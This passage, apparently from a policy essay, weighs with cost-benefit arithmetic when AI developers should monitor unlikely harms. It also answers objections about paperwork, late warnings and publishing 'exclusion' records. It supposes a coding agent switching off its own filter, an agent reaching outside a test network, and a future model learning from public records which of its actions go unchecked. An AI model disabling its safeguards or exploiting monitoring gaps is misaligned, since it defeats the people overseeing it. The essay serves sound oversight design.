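The indicator pays for itself if the probability is above 1 in 250,000.

A tenfold error in any of the three numbers changes the answer tenfold, but the decision depends mostly on the probability, because that is the number the team knows least about. The chance that a warning works can't be more than twice the assumed 50%, and a team might know the loss to within a factor of three or so. Its estimate of the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, because very small estimates are often wrong for reasons that the people making them haven't considered.

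The three specialists disagreed about whether the coding agent would switch off its own filter, so the value of watching depends on how the team combines their estimates. For a $10 billion loss, watching is worth $5,000 a year using the median estimate and about $170,000 a year using the mean. The mean is the right one to use here because the value of watching is proportional to the probability. The decision then depends almost entirely on the most worried specialist's estimate, so the team should spend its time finding out whether that person is right.

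The test agent's record has the same problem. If serious harm would cost $20 million, watching is worth only $100 a year at the recorded probability of 1 in 100,000. But if the team allows for the chance that it is wrong about the network's isolation, the probability could easily be 1 in 1,000, which would make watching worth $10,000 a year. An automatic alert for outside traffic may well cost less than that.

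Developers can also underestimate the value of monitoring by leaving out benefits. One indicator may cover many scenarios. If the same traffic alert would warn of ten separate harms, each with a probability of one in a million and a loss of $10 billion, it is worth $50,000 a year rather than the $5,000 it would be worth for one harm. A developer might also count only the losses it would pay itself. If it would pay $500 million of a $10 billion loss that has a probability of one in 100,000, monitoring is worth $2,500 a year to the developer but $50,000 to society as a whole.

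The formula can also help set an expiry date for the exclusion. Suppose a scenario has a probability of one in a million that doubles every four months. It will reach the break-even point of 1 in 250,000 after two doublings, or eight months, so the exclusion should expire before then. If the first estimate was four times too low, the scenario is already at the break-even point and the developer should be watching it now.

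### Paperwork, late warnings and publication

One objection is that exclusion records will become paperwork. If a developer keeps 40 records, renews each three times a year and spends three hours on each renewal, the work takes 360 hours a year, or about nine weeks of one person's time. That is manageable, but staff renewing dozens of records will be tempted to copy the old text. Requiring at least one new piece of evidence for each renewal would make copying harder. Staff would also take the records more seriously if work couldn't continue without them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If that documentation had to include a current exclusion record, an expired one could hold up a run.

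A second objection, that indicators come too late, is harder to answer. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but it published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic also lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow. If a warning arrives after the harm, *q* is zero and so is the value of watching, whatever the probability. A scenario that could go from first sign to disaster faster than anyone could respond therefore needs a safeguard in advance rather than a low-effort indicator.

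For slower scenarios, developers can improve the odds by choosing an early sign and agreeing on the response beforehand. Traffic leaving a test network is an early sign, since an agent has to reach another company's computer before it can damage anything there. Network logs are also useful whether or not a model behaves normally during a test. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

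The third objection is that publishing the records could help attackers by showing them what nobody is watching. Anthropic redacts text from its public sabotage report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. In sabotage scenarios, the potential attacker is a model, and a future model might learn from a public list which of its actions nobody checks.

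The objection is much weaker for accidents. A criminal gains little from reading that a developer considers its test network isolated, but another developer might read it and check its own network. For misuse and sabotage, a company could publish the number of exclusions, the broad kind of harm, what it means by "implausible" and the expiry dates, and show the rest only to reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which METR gets employee-like access and publishes its conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, one of the four organisations that will assess OpenAI from inside, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Reviewers with such access could read the full exclusion records and publish how many exclusions they had asked the company to reopen.
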